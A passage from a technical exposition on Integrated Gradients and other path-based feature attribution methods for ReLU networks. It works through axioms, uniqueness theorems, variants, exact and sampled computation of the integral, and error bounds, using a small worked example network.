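For a ReLU network, the integral is simple arithmetic. On each stretch with a constant gradient, an input receives its partial derivative times the distance it moves. On the small network's line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), x1 moves by 2/3 and x2 by 1/3 in each of the three stretches:

| Stretch of t | Gradient | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
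| 0 to 1/3 | (2, −1) | 4/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | (1, −2) | 2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | (1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Whole line | | 8/3 | −2/3 | 2 |

The inputs receive shares even in the middle stretch, where the output stays flat, because the rises in x1 and x2 have effects that cancel.

Other paths divide the change differently. If x1 changes first, the output rises from 0 to 3 at (2, 0) and then falls to 2 as x2 changes. If x2 changes first, the output stays at 0 until (0, 1) and then rises to 2 as x1 changes. An input's average share over all orders in which the inputs can change is called its Shapley value.

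| Rule | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 3 | −1 |
| x2 first | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 5/2 | −1/2 |
| IG | 8/3 | −2/3 |

Every row adds up to 2, because the total depends only on the output at the two ends of the path. The share of x1 varies between rows because the effect of x1 depends on x2. With x2 at 0, unit c stays on as x1 rises, and the slope in x1 is 2 up to x1 = 1 and 1 after that. With x2 at 1, c is never on and the slope is 1 throughout. The path determines the value of x2 during each part of the rise in x1. If F were the sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2, the slope in x1 would not depend on x2 and every path would give the same shares.

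Requiring the shares to add up to the correct total hardly restricts them, because a path that repeats a loop can make them arbitrarily large in magnitude. Going once around the rectangle from (0, 0) through (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0) adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the share of x1 and −1 to the share of x2. After n loops followed by the straight line, the shares are 8/3 + n and −2/3 − n, which still add up to 2.

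### The axioms and where they come from

Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice with axioms, properties they think any attribution method should have. The first is completeness, which path methods satisfy because of the identity for the total change.

All path methods share IG's implementation invariance away from kinks, because their formula contains only partial derivatives of F. Sundararajan and colleagues show that some other methods lack this property. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences and combines them layer by layer, but the chain rule does not hold for such ratios when units have several inputs.

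Linearity requires the attributions for aF + bG to be a times those for F plus b times those for G. Path-integrated gradients satisfy this axiom if the path does not depend on the function, because differentiation and integration are both linear. The axiom is natural for an ensemble whose output is a weighted average of several models' outputs.

The dummy axiom requires an attribution of 0 for any input that never affects the output. Path-integrated gradients satisfy it because the partial derivative with respect to such an input is 0 everywhere, so its integral along the path is also 0.

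Sensitivity requires that when a baseline and an input differ in a single entry and have different outputs, that entry receives a nonzero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues derive this from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the derivation also needs the path to be monotone, meaning that no entry ever reverses direction. On a monotone path, entries with the same value at both ends stay constant and receive 0, so the entry that differs receives the whole change in output. Without monotonicity, sensitivity can fail. In the small network, the input (2, 0) differs from the baseline only in x1, and its output is 3 higher. A path that goes around the rectangle three times in reverse and then straight to (2, 0) attributes 0 to x1 and 3 to x2.

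Symmetry requires two inputs to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and their values are equal at both the baseline and the input being explained. Their values then stay equal along the straight line, so their partial derivatives are equal there too. Lerma and Lucas illustrate how other paths can fail, using the product x1 · x2 and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution to x1 is the area of the unit square below the path, and the attribution to x2 is the area above it. The straight line divides the square equally, while a path that completes the change in x1 before changing x2 attributes everything to x2.

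Sarpong and Commey list all these properties for IG under the assumption that the function is differentiable on the line. Most ReLU networks are not differentiable at a few points on the line, but these points do not affect the integrals.

### The claim of uniqueness

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that, conversely, only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

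They took the first step from the economics of cost sharing, where the inputs are the demands of several parties, F is the cost of meeting them, and an attribution is one party's share of the bill. IG corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley introduced in 1974. The uniqueness result is a theorem that Friedman published in 2004. It shows that if a rule never assigns negative shares and satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, it is an average over monotone paths. Such averages include the Shapley value and rules that use a single monotone path.

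Lundstrom and colleagues object that the theorem relies on assumptions about costs that do not hold for networks. Higher demand never lowers a cost, the baseline is always zero demand, the cost function is continuously differentiable, and a share of a bill cannot be negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which permits methods that Friedman's conditions exclude.

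Their counterexample is the product x1 · x2, with a path from the baseline (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the input (1, 0). This path gives the attributions (1, −1). A single ReLU, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), gets the same attributions, because its output stays at 0 until (0, 1), then rises by 1 as x1 increases and falls by 1 as x2 decreases. Both functions are non-decreasing in each input, so every monotone path between these points gives non-negative attributions, and so does every average of such paths. The method that uses the path above satisfies all four axioms but is not such an average, so the claim is false if "path methods" means monotone ones, as in Friedman's theorem. It is an open question whether the axioms still force a method to be some average over paths, monotone or not.

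To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no attribution may be negative. Their proof turns the network problem into a cost-sharing one:

1. Shift and reflect the inputs so that the baseline is zero and every input rises.
2. Add a linear function c · x with coefficients large enough to make the sum non-decreasing. This is possible because the derivatives of F are bounded.
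3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the sum.
4. Use linearity to subtract the attributions of c · x.

The result is again an average over monotone paths. The proof applies directly to continuously differentiable functions. For ReLU networks, it also requires that almost every path in the average meet kinks only on a set of total length zero.

The new axiom excludes the detours, but some non-monotone paths arise naturally. Conductance, which attributes the output to units inside a network, applies the path formula to the values of a hidden layer while the input moves in a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the path these values take need not be monotone. In the small network, for example, c rises from 0 to 1 over the first third of the line and falls back to 0 over the second third.

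### Symmetry does not single out the straight line

The second step of the claim fails too. The symmetry axiom says nothing about two inputs with different values at the baseline or at the input, so it leaves the path free to bend in those cases. Lerma and Lucas construct such a path for two inputs. With baseline p and input q, it is

γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + t(qᵢ − pᵢ) − t(1 − t) · K · sgn(qᵢ − pᵢ)

K = (p1 − p2)² + (q1 − q2)²

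where sgn is the sign of the displacement. If p1 = p2 and q1 = q2, then K = 0 and the path is straight, as symmetry demands. Otherwise it can curve. Lerma and Lucas state that the path is monotone, but this holds only if K is no larger than either input's displacement. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a similar example that is monotone for all inputs between 0 and 1.

In the small network, K = 1 is small enough and gives the path (t + t², t²). Along this path, a1 switches on at (3/4, 1/4) and c switches off when x2 reaches 2/3. The share of x1 is 2 · 3/4 + 1 · 5/4 = 11/4, and the share of x2 is −1/4 − 2 · 5/12 + 1/3 = −3/4. The total is 2, as always, but the shares differ from those of IG. Lerma and Lucas call their path an artificial modification of the straight line and see no reason to use it, since they object to the proof of uniqueness and not to IG.

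This path depends on the units of measurement, which is a practical reason to reject it. If we measure x2 in units half as large, the input to explain becomes (2, 2), K becomes 0 and the path becomes straight. The shares change from (11/4, −3/4) to (8/3, −2/3), although the model and the case are the same.

### Later characterisations of IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this requirement affine scale invariance and take it as an axiom. Changing an input's units or zero point, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not affect the attributions. They prove that IG is the only method that uses a single monotone path and satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. Scale invariance makes every path a stretched copy of one path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). All inputs have equal values at the start and end of that path, so symmetry requires it to be the diagonal.

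This theorem does not rule out the Shapley value, which averages over many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues had already conceded that it satisfies their axioms, and they objected mainly to the computation it requires. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, changing the 10,000 inputs one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while IG needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The two methods can also give different results. For min(x1, x2) with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3), IG gives the whole change to x1 because x1 is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

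Another theorem of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn separates IG from the Shapley value with an axiom called proportionality. If the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, the shares must be proportional to the inputs. IG is the only attribution method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. For unit a1 alone, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with the input (2, 1), IG gives (4/3, 2/3), which is proportional to the inputs, while the Shapley value gives (3/2, 1/2). Proportionality is easy to defend when the inputs are dollars in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning.

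A third result replaces proportionality and scale invariance with symmetric monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the partial derivative of F with respect to one input is nowhere larger than the partial derivative of G with respect to another, the first input's attribution per unit of displacement cannot be larger than the second's. IG is again the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or stating symmetric monotonicity with small finite changes instead of derivatives.

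The last characterisation starts from products of powers of the inputs. For the function x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 with a baseline of zeros, IG gives x1 100/101 of the change and x2 1/101, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides the change equally. If a method divides all such products as IG does, and its attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials converge to its attributions for the function, then it agrees with IG on every analytic function. ReLU networks are not analytic, so the result extends to them only through the softplus approximation, and only on lines that do not run along kinks.

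All these theorems depend on axioms that a reader may reject, and for ReLU networks they cover only cases where IG is defined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single method is best for every purpose.

### Paths that depend on the model

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) gives axioms under which the path integral is the only possible attribution formula for a fixed smooth path. The path itself still has to be chosen, and most recent variants of IG are proposals for how to choose it.

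*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) aims to remove the speckle that IG often leaves on irrelevant parts of an image. They found that the gradient along the straight line can be large even where the output hardly changes, so pixels with no net effect receive large shares. This happens in the middle stretch of the small network. At each step, Guided IG therefore considers the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and changes only the 10% of them with the smallest absolute partial derivatives. Pixels with large derivatives change last.

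Guided IG's path is monotone, so the method still satisfies completeness, sensitivity and dummy, and it also satisfies implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove symmetry too, but leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study. A small example shows that additivity fails. Let F = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that moves one input at a time. For F + 2x1, the partial derivative with respect to x2 is always smaller, so x2 moves first and the attributions are (3, 0). For F + 2x2, x1 moves first and the attributions are (0, 3). The added terms contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2) on any path, so additivity would require the attributions of F to be both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

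The rule can also lead the path onto a kink. Near (0, 0) in the small network, the partial derivatives are 2 and −1 where x2 < 2x1, so only x2 moves, towards the line x2 = 2x1. Where x2 > 2x1, both derivatives are 0, so both inputs move, which takes the path back towards that line. With very small steps, the path follows this kink up to (1/3, 2/3).

Each step of Guided IG depends on the previous gradient, so the steps for one image cannot run in parallel. With N inputs, the path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line and can pass through images unlike any in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues scored how well attributions pick out the pixels that human annotators had marked, where 1 is perfect. For one ImageNet classifier, Guided IG raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. For a model that detects diabetic eye disease, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the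 path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised that score to 0.863.

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for the shortest path under a measure of length that comes from the model:

length = ∫₀¹ |∇F(x(t)) · x′(t)| dt

They want the path to avoid regions with large gradients. They also propose an axiom against cancellation, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. Their main theorem states that a path method satisfies this axiom exactly when its path is the shortest one. The theorem can't be true as stated. For F = 2x1 − x2, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1.

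The trouble is that this length measures the total up-and-down movement of the output, so every path on which the output never reverses direction is equally short. In the small network, the straight line and the path that changes x2 first both have the minimum length, 2. But their attributions are (8/3, −2/3) and (2, 0), and only the second pair is free of cancellation. In practice, Salek and Enguehard compute something different. For models with few inputs, they search a graph of sampled points and weight each edge by the length of the gradient times the distance travelled. Unlike the length above, this penalises steep regions whatever the direction of travel. For images, they use a heuristic that balances steepness against distance from the straight line, and they say that the theorem's guarantee then holds only approximately.

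The survey in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) shows little agreement on what makes a good path. Guided IG avoids steep gradients, whereas IG² follows them to stay out of flat regions. Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. Manifold methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic, and MA-GIG combines this with Guided IG's selection of inputs. A pixel's value may overshoot and return along a path of blurred or generated images, which makes the path non-monotone. The pixel can then receive a share of the output change even if its value is the same at both ends.

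### Variants that change more than the path

*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for a small set of inputs that preserves the model's prediction. The paper argues that IG scores redundant copies of an input equally, so copies of one strong input can fill the top of the ranking. In its formal example, the copies enter through a maximum and are tied along the whole line, so the equal scores depend on how the gradient is defined at the kink. Greedy PIG runs IG, records the scores of the top inputs, sets those inputs to their final values, and runs IG again on the rest.

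This gives up completeness. In the small network, with one input selected per round, the first round gives scores of (8/3, −2/3) and selects x1. The second round starts from (2, 0), where raising x2 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The final scores are (8/3, −1), which add up to 5/3 instead of the total change of 2. They differ because the score for x1 comes from a line on which both inputs move, but the method then moves x1 alone, which changes the output by 3. Axiotis and colleagues report that their method did not return negative scores in practice, but it gives x2 a score of −1 in this example.

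*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide the change in output over each small step among the inputs, using weights that depend on the gradient. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so completeness is automatic. One of these methods, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), uses weights proportional to the squared partial derivatives. In the small network, it divides the first rise of 1 into 4/5 and 1/5, and the last rise of 1 into two halves. The flat stretch contributes nothing, so the total shares are (1.3, 0.7).

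IDGI therefore gives x2 a positive share where IG gives it −2/3. In the first third of the line, raising x2 lowers the output, but IDGI still attributes part of the rise to x2 because its weights are non-negative. The weights also don't depend on how far each input moves. If x2 stays at 0 while x1 rises from 0 to 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) rises by 1, and IDGI attributes half of that rise to x2. IG belongs to this family only approximately, because its shares within a step can have opposite signs and can be nonzero when the output does not change.

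### What happens to the constant

Gradient times input includes only the products aᵢxᵢ from the local formula a · x + c(D) and leaves out the constant c(D). At (2, 1) in the small network, that constant is −1.

Full-gradient methods keep this term and assign it to the units whose biases produce it. At (2, 1), they assign 2 to x1, 1 to x2 and −1 to the bias of a1. At the halfway point (1, 0.5), they assign 1 to x1, −1 to x2 and +1 to the same bias, because its multiplier at the output is now −1. The terms add up to the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs, so these methods need no baseline.

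The division among the biases depends on how the network is written. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), unit a1 can be replaced by

(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

At (2, 1), the ReLU in this expression is off, and the −1 belongs to the bias of a direct affine connection instead of a hidden unit. Both versions have the same gradient and total constant, but a different unit receives the constant. Full-gradient methods therefore satisfy implementation invariance for the inputs but not for the biases.

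IG has no separate term for the constant, although c(D) changes each time the path enters a new linear region. Because the output is continuous, a change in a · x exactly offsets the change in c(D) at each border, and the changing gradient includes this effect in the input attributions. With a baseline of zeros, the IG attributions add up to F(x) − F(0) and gradient times input adds up to F(x) − c(D). The first total minus the second is c(D) − F(0), which is −1 in the small network, where F(0) = 0. Subtracting gradient times input, (2, 1), from the IG attributions, (8/3, −2/3), gives (2/3, −5/3), so IG in effect divides the constant of −1 between the inputs, adding 2/3 to the share of x1 and subtracting 5/3 from that of x2.

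## Computing the integral exactly and by sampling

Along a straight line through the input space of a ReLU network, the path integral is a finite sum, so a program can compute it exactly once it has found every point where a unit switches on or off. Most software instead averages the gradient over a few dozen to a thousand points. Averaging takes less computation and works for any differentiable network, but it introduces errors. The usual check is whether the attributions add up to the change in output, and they can do so even when individual attributions are wrong.

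### ExactLine, layer by layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur call their exact method ExactLine. It starts with the whole line as one part and takes it through the network a layer at a time. An affine layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so it never splits a part. At a ReLU layer, each unit's sum is affine along the part, and its values at the two ends determine where it crosses zero. If the sum is u at the start and v at the end, it crosses at the fraction

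−u/(v − u)

of the way along. If this fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, ExactLine splits the part there. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so the same fraction locates the crossing on the original line of inputs. The smaller parts then go to the next layer, which may split them again.

This procedure finds the two breakpoints calculated earlier on the small network's line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The first layer splits the line at t = 1/3, where a1 switches on. Between t = 1/3 and t = 1, c's sum falls from 1 to −1 and crosses zero halfway, at t = 1/3 + (1/2)·(2/3) = 2/3.

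No unit switches inside any of the three resulting stretches, so one gradient from each is enough. ExactLine computes the gradient at each midpoint, here t = 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and multiplies each component by the change in the corresponding input over that stretch. Adding these products across the stretches gives the inputs' exact shares, 8/3 and −2/3.

Max pooling needs a different rule. ExactLine computes where each other value in a group would overtake the current largest, moves to the nearest of these positions, and repeats the calculation from there.

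For l ReLU layers of m units each, the earlier bound of (m + 1)ˡ stretches grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth. Some networks come fairly close to it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four ReLUs per layer that has 4ˡ affine pieces after l layers, compared with the bound of 5ˡ.

### How many stretches a line has in practice

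Such networks need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, which removed most of its pieces. They also proved that when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training, the average number of stretches on a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units and the segment's length. Under ordinary random weights, a unit's sum oscillates little along a line and crosses zero only a few times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of stretches, whichever layer it is in. The constant depends on the layer widths, and their upper bound for it becomes very large in networks that are both deep and narrow.

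The proof covers random weights, so they tested trained networks by experiment. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, they counted the exact number of stretches along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the count was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and never moved far from its starting value.

*On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) extends the analysis of random networks to other piecewise-affine activation functions. By contrast, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restrict the weights so that a network of depth d starts with exactly 2ᵈ pieces and keeps this exponential count throughout training.

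For larger image classifiers, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, move along the line one switch at a time. They use one forward pass to find the nearest switch ahead, step just past it, and repeat. A minimum step length guards against rounding errors but can skip very short stretches. On networks with 8 and 18 layers, they found more stretches after training than before it on most paths.

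They also measured how far the output departs from a straight line between its values at the ends of each segment. This departure correlated weakly at most with the number of stretches, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27. A segment with two stretches whose gradients are very different can be harder to sample accurately than one with thousands of stretches whose gradients are nearly the same.

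### The CIFAR-10 experiment of 2019

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact attributions to measure the error of sampled ones. They took three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and computed attributions for each test image relative to a black baseline. The sampled version used a left sum, which takes the gradient at the start of each of m equal steps. They chose m by the usual rule of taking enough samples for the attributions to add up approximately to the change in output.

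| Network | Error under the stopping rule | Exact stretches | Samples for 5% error: left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convsmall | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| convmedium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| convbig | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The totals were approximately right, but the attributions were wrong by 24 to 45% on average. The last three columns give the average number of samples needed to bring the attributions within 5% of the exact ones. A right sum takes the gradient at the end of each step, and a trapezoidal sum is the average of the left and right sums. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal sum, although it was less accurate than the other two for some images in every network.

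Some sample sizes gave accurate results by luck. For example, 5 samples might do well where 4 or 6 did badly. To exclude such cases, Sotoudeh and Thakur required the error to stay within 5% for up to five more samples. They also left out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so the averages somewhat understate how many samples were needed.

Even so, sampling needed far fewer gradients than the exact method, which takes one per stretch. Finding the stretches took seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, but over an hour for networks built for ImageNet, mainly because of their large max-pooling layers. Those networks could also need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. These figures are from 2019, for an implementation that ran only on CPUs.

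ExactLine is exact only up to rounding error, which can shift a breakpoint slightly. If a breakpoint moves by ε and the partial derivative with respect to input i jumps by J there, input i's share changes by at most |dᵢ|Jε, where dᵢ is that input's displacement.

### Gradients on the way to an adversarial image

An adversarial image is an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies it. An influential explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the network is affine between the original image and the altered one. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this assumption with ExactLine and found many breakpoints on the line between the two images. On a normally trained MNIST network, the line towards the adversarial image had a median of 1.36 times as many affine stretches as a random line of the same length.

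The harm from many breakpoints depends on how much the gradient changes at them. The gradients on the stretches differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, weighted by length. A single gradient can therefore describe the network poorly even over a change that a person cannot see.

However, the comparison used the whole gradient, and any part perpendicular to the line does not affect the output along the line. The 250% figure is therefore better evidence against using one gradient to divide the change among the pixels than against using it to predict the total change.

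### An error bound for N steps

To bound the sampling error, let pᵢ(t) be the partial derivative with respect to input i at position t. The exact share of input i is dᵢ times the integral of pᵢ from 0 to 1. Divide the line into N equal steps and sample one point s_k in each. On step k, the error in the share is at most

(|dᵢ|/N) × (largest value of |pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(s_k)| on the step)

The difference in the second factor cannot exceed the total variation of pᵢ on that step, which is the sum of all its rises and falls, each counted as positive. Adding up the N steps gives

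|error in share i| ≤ |dᵢ|Vᵢ/N

where Vᵢ is the total variation of pᵢ along the whole line. In a ReLU network, this is the sum of the absolute jumps in pᵢ at the breakpoints. A thousand tiny jumps can therefore do less harm than one large one.

With midpoints, each sample is at most half a step from any point it represents, so the bound falls to |dᵢ|Vᵢ/(2N). The trapezoidal sum, which averages the left and right sums, has the same bound. A jump of size J just after a sample point can shift the left sum by nearly |dᵢ|J/N but barely shifts the right sum, so their average is off by about half as much. This is consistent with the trapezoidal sum's advantage on CIFAR-10.

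In the small network, the partial derivative with respect to x1 is 2, then 1, then 1, so V₁ = 1. For x2 it is −1, then −2, then 1, so V₂ = 1 + 3 = 4. Four midpoints, at t = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, give the gradients (2, −1), (1, −2), (1, −2) and (1, 1). Their average is (5/4, −1), and multiplying by the displacement (2, 1) gives

(5/2, −1)

These shares sum to 3/2 instead of 2. Their absolute errors are 1/6 and 1/3, within the midpoint bounds of 1/4 and 1/2. Eight midpoints give (11/4, −1/2), which halves both errors. But accuracy does not improve steadily with N. Three midpoints give the exact shares because one falls in each third of the line, so going from three samples to four makes the result worse.

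A left sum has another problem here, because its first sample is the baseline, which lies on a kink. Common software returns (0, 0) as the gradient there. With four steps, the left sum is (2, −1/2), whose components also add up to 3/2.

### Faster rates and uneven samples

Error bounds in recent papers often look better than this one. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an error bound proportional to 1/N² for the midpoint sum. On a model with a known exact answer, the measured error fell from 0.4% with 5 points to about 0.0001% with 300. *GRALIS* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for the midpoint sum, and *IGU-LoRA* (2026) uses one for the trapezoidal sum.

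All three bounds assume that the integrand has a second derivative along the path. The partial derivatives of a ReLU network jump, so the bounds do not apply. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) claims only a rate of 1/N, for the right sum, but its bound requires a Lipschitz continuous gradient, which also rules out jumps.

More sophisticated integration rules do not solve the problem. Gauss–Legendre quadrature positions and weights its points so that its estimates converge very fast for smooth integrands. *Asymptotic Error Analysis of Gauss Quadrature for Nonsmooth Functions* (2025) shows that a single kink in the integrand slows the error's decay to 1/n² for n points. In IG the integrand is the gradient, which has jumps, and a jump generally slows the decay to 1/n. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley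 Attribution in GNNs* (2026) instead changes the network to use polynomial functions, which can be integrated exactly.

Evenly spaced points still have an advantage over random ones. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average over randomly chosen baselines on the line and show that this equals a weighted integral. With m samples, the error shrinks at a rate of 1/m for an evenly spaced sum, compared with 1/√m for random draws. They state the result for smooth models, but the 1/m rate also holds for ReLU networks because the weighted partial derivative has bounded variation there too.

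Samples can also be closer together where the gradient changes most. If step k has length h_k and pᵢ has variation Vᵢₖ on it, the error in share i is at most |dᵢ| Σ h_kVᵢₖ, so short steps help most where the variation is large. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) estimates where the gradient changes most from 200 images and uses the same sample points for every other image. For IG on an ImageNet classifier, the gradient changed most about a tenth of the way from black to the photograph. With 16 samples, these points reduced the average gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output from 71% to 40% of that change. With 128 samples, the gap was about 6.5% either way.

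*XU-RS* (2026) uses 2,048 sample points for each of five baselines and 512 for each of the other 123. This requires 28% as many gradients as using 2,048 points for all 128. Nobody ran the full calculation, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

### What a completeness check can detect

Completeness makes a sampled attribution easy to check, because running the network on the input and the baseline gives the exact total that the attributions should sum to. Swain and Singhi report that Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding samples until the sum is within 5% of this total. But the gap between the sum and the total measures only the net error. If the gap is G, the absolute errors in the attributions add up to at least G, so with n inputs at least one attribution is wrong by G/n or more. A gap of zero doesn't limit the size of the individual errors, because positive and negative errors can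 cancel.

For example, suppose someone samples the small network at t = 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 and gives the three gradients equal weight. The gradients are (1, −2), (1, 1) and (1, 1), with an average of (1, 0), so the shares are

(2, 0)

The sampled shares, 2 and 0, add up to the exact change in output, but the correct IG shares are 8/3 and −2/3. The three points miss the first third of the line, where x1 has its largest effect. The error bound does not apply because it requires a sample in every step. The result also looks plausible because (2, 0) is the correct division for the path that changes x2 first.

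Sometimes the check passes however inaccurate the sampled shares are. In the earlier example, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) stays at 0 on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the exact IG shares are 1 and −1. A single sample near the start gives (0, 0), and one near the end gives (2, −2). Both pairs sum to the correct total of 0, as does the result of any other choice of points and weights, because every gradient on the line has a dot product of 0 with the displacement.

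*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* proves that the completeness error equals the absolute numerical error of the path integral. This holds for the integral that gives the total change, but not for the separate integrals that give the shares. Swain and Singhi correctly describe the completeness error as a lower bound on the true error. The two are equal only when there is a single input or when no two errors have opposite signs.

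Many researchers still choose the number of samples from the gap alone. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the gap levelled off at about 500 steps for three language models. It was more erratic for a fourth, Qwen, which was given 1,000 steps. These step counts are based on when the totals settled, and the shares may have needed more or fewer steps.

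*GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares attributions from m and 2m steps in a model of the Earth system. The pattern of attributions was stable from m = 4, although the completeness gap at m = 4 still varied considerably between cases. The comparison uses correlations, which do not change if every attribution is too large by the same factor. An attribution map can therefore reliably show which inputs matter most and still give the wrong amounts.

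*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) compares step counts more thoroughly, for contributions that follow routes through a network. It takes the values at 512 steps as a reference and measures the change in each contribution, the overlap between lists of the largest ones, and the completeness gap. At 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. This is strong evidence of convergence but not a guarantee, because the reference is itself a sampled result.

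### A practical order of checks

These checks run from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. **Check the two ends.** Run the network on the baseline and the input, and record the change in output. Make sure the gradient belongs to the same output, since a class score and its probability have different gradients.
2. **Check the total.** Compute the shares from N midpoints and compare their sum with that change. If the gap is large, double N. A gap that stays large as N grows points to a programming error or a layer that breaks the assumptions of the proof. Compare the gap with the size of the shares as well, because the total change may be close to zero.
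3. **Check each share.** Repeat the calculation with 2N midpoints and look at the largest change in any share, not just at a correlation or ranking. In the small network, going from four midpoints to eight moves the share of x2 from −1 to −1/2.
4. **Compare with exact shares on some test inputs.** Use the errors on these inputs to choose N for the rest, as Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend.

Two sampled results can agree because both miss the same narrow stretch of the path. This matters in an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, where sampling along one line of inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network missed an interval in which the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one. A missed stretch is less serious for attributions, because it affects a share only in proportion to its length and to how much the gradient differs there.

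For the fourth check, comparing activation patterns is a simple alternative to ExactLine. If the same units are on at both ends of a part, the whole part lies in one activation region, because these regions are convex, and one gradient gives its exact contribution. If the patterns differ, we split the part in half and test each half. The parts that still contain a switch get shorter with every round, and the error they can cause shrinks in proportion to their length.

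## Smooth layers and layers that jump

Few current language models are plain ReLU networks. Most use smooth activation functions and multiply and divide computed values by one another, so their outputs are curved functions of their inputs. Integrating the gradient along a path still gives the exact change in output, because this identity holds under weaker conditions than piecewise affinity. However, it requires continuity, which some layers in current use lack.

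### What the identity requires

Let x(t) be the path and g(t) the output along it. Two conditions are enough:

1. The value of g at any t equals its starting value plus the integral of its slope. Mathematicians call such functions absolutely continuous. Every Lipschitz continuous function of t qualifies, and so do some others, such as √t, whose slope is infinite at 0.
2. The model F has a gradient at almost every point of the path, so that the slope of g is ∇F(x(t)) · x′(t).

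Neither condition involves inputs far from the path or limits the number of different gradients on it. Piecewise affinity means there are only finitely many gradients along a straight line, so the integral reduces to an exact finite sum. In a smooth model, the gradient usually changes all along the line, so the integral has to be approximated.

In return, sampling converges faster, as the error bounds for smooth integrands suggest. For example, the activation function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) rises by 1.762 between z = 0 and z = 2. Estimating this rise by sampling the derivative at one midpoint gives 1.855, while two midpoints give 1.781 and four give 1.766. Each doubling of the number of midpoints divides the error by at least four.

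### Why transformer layers qualify

If a function has continuous derivatives near a line segment, its gradient is bounded on the segment, so the function is Lipschitz continuous along it. Sums, products and compositions of such functions have the same property, as do quotients whose denominator stays away from zero. We can therefore check a model one layer at a time.

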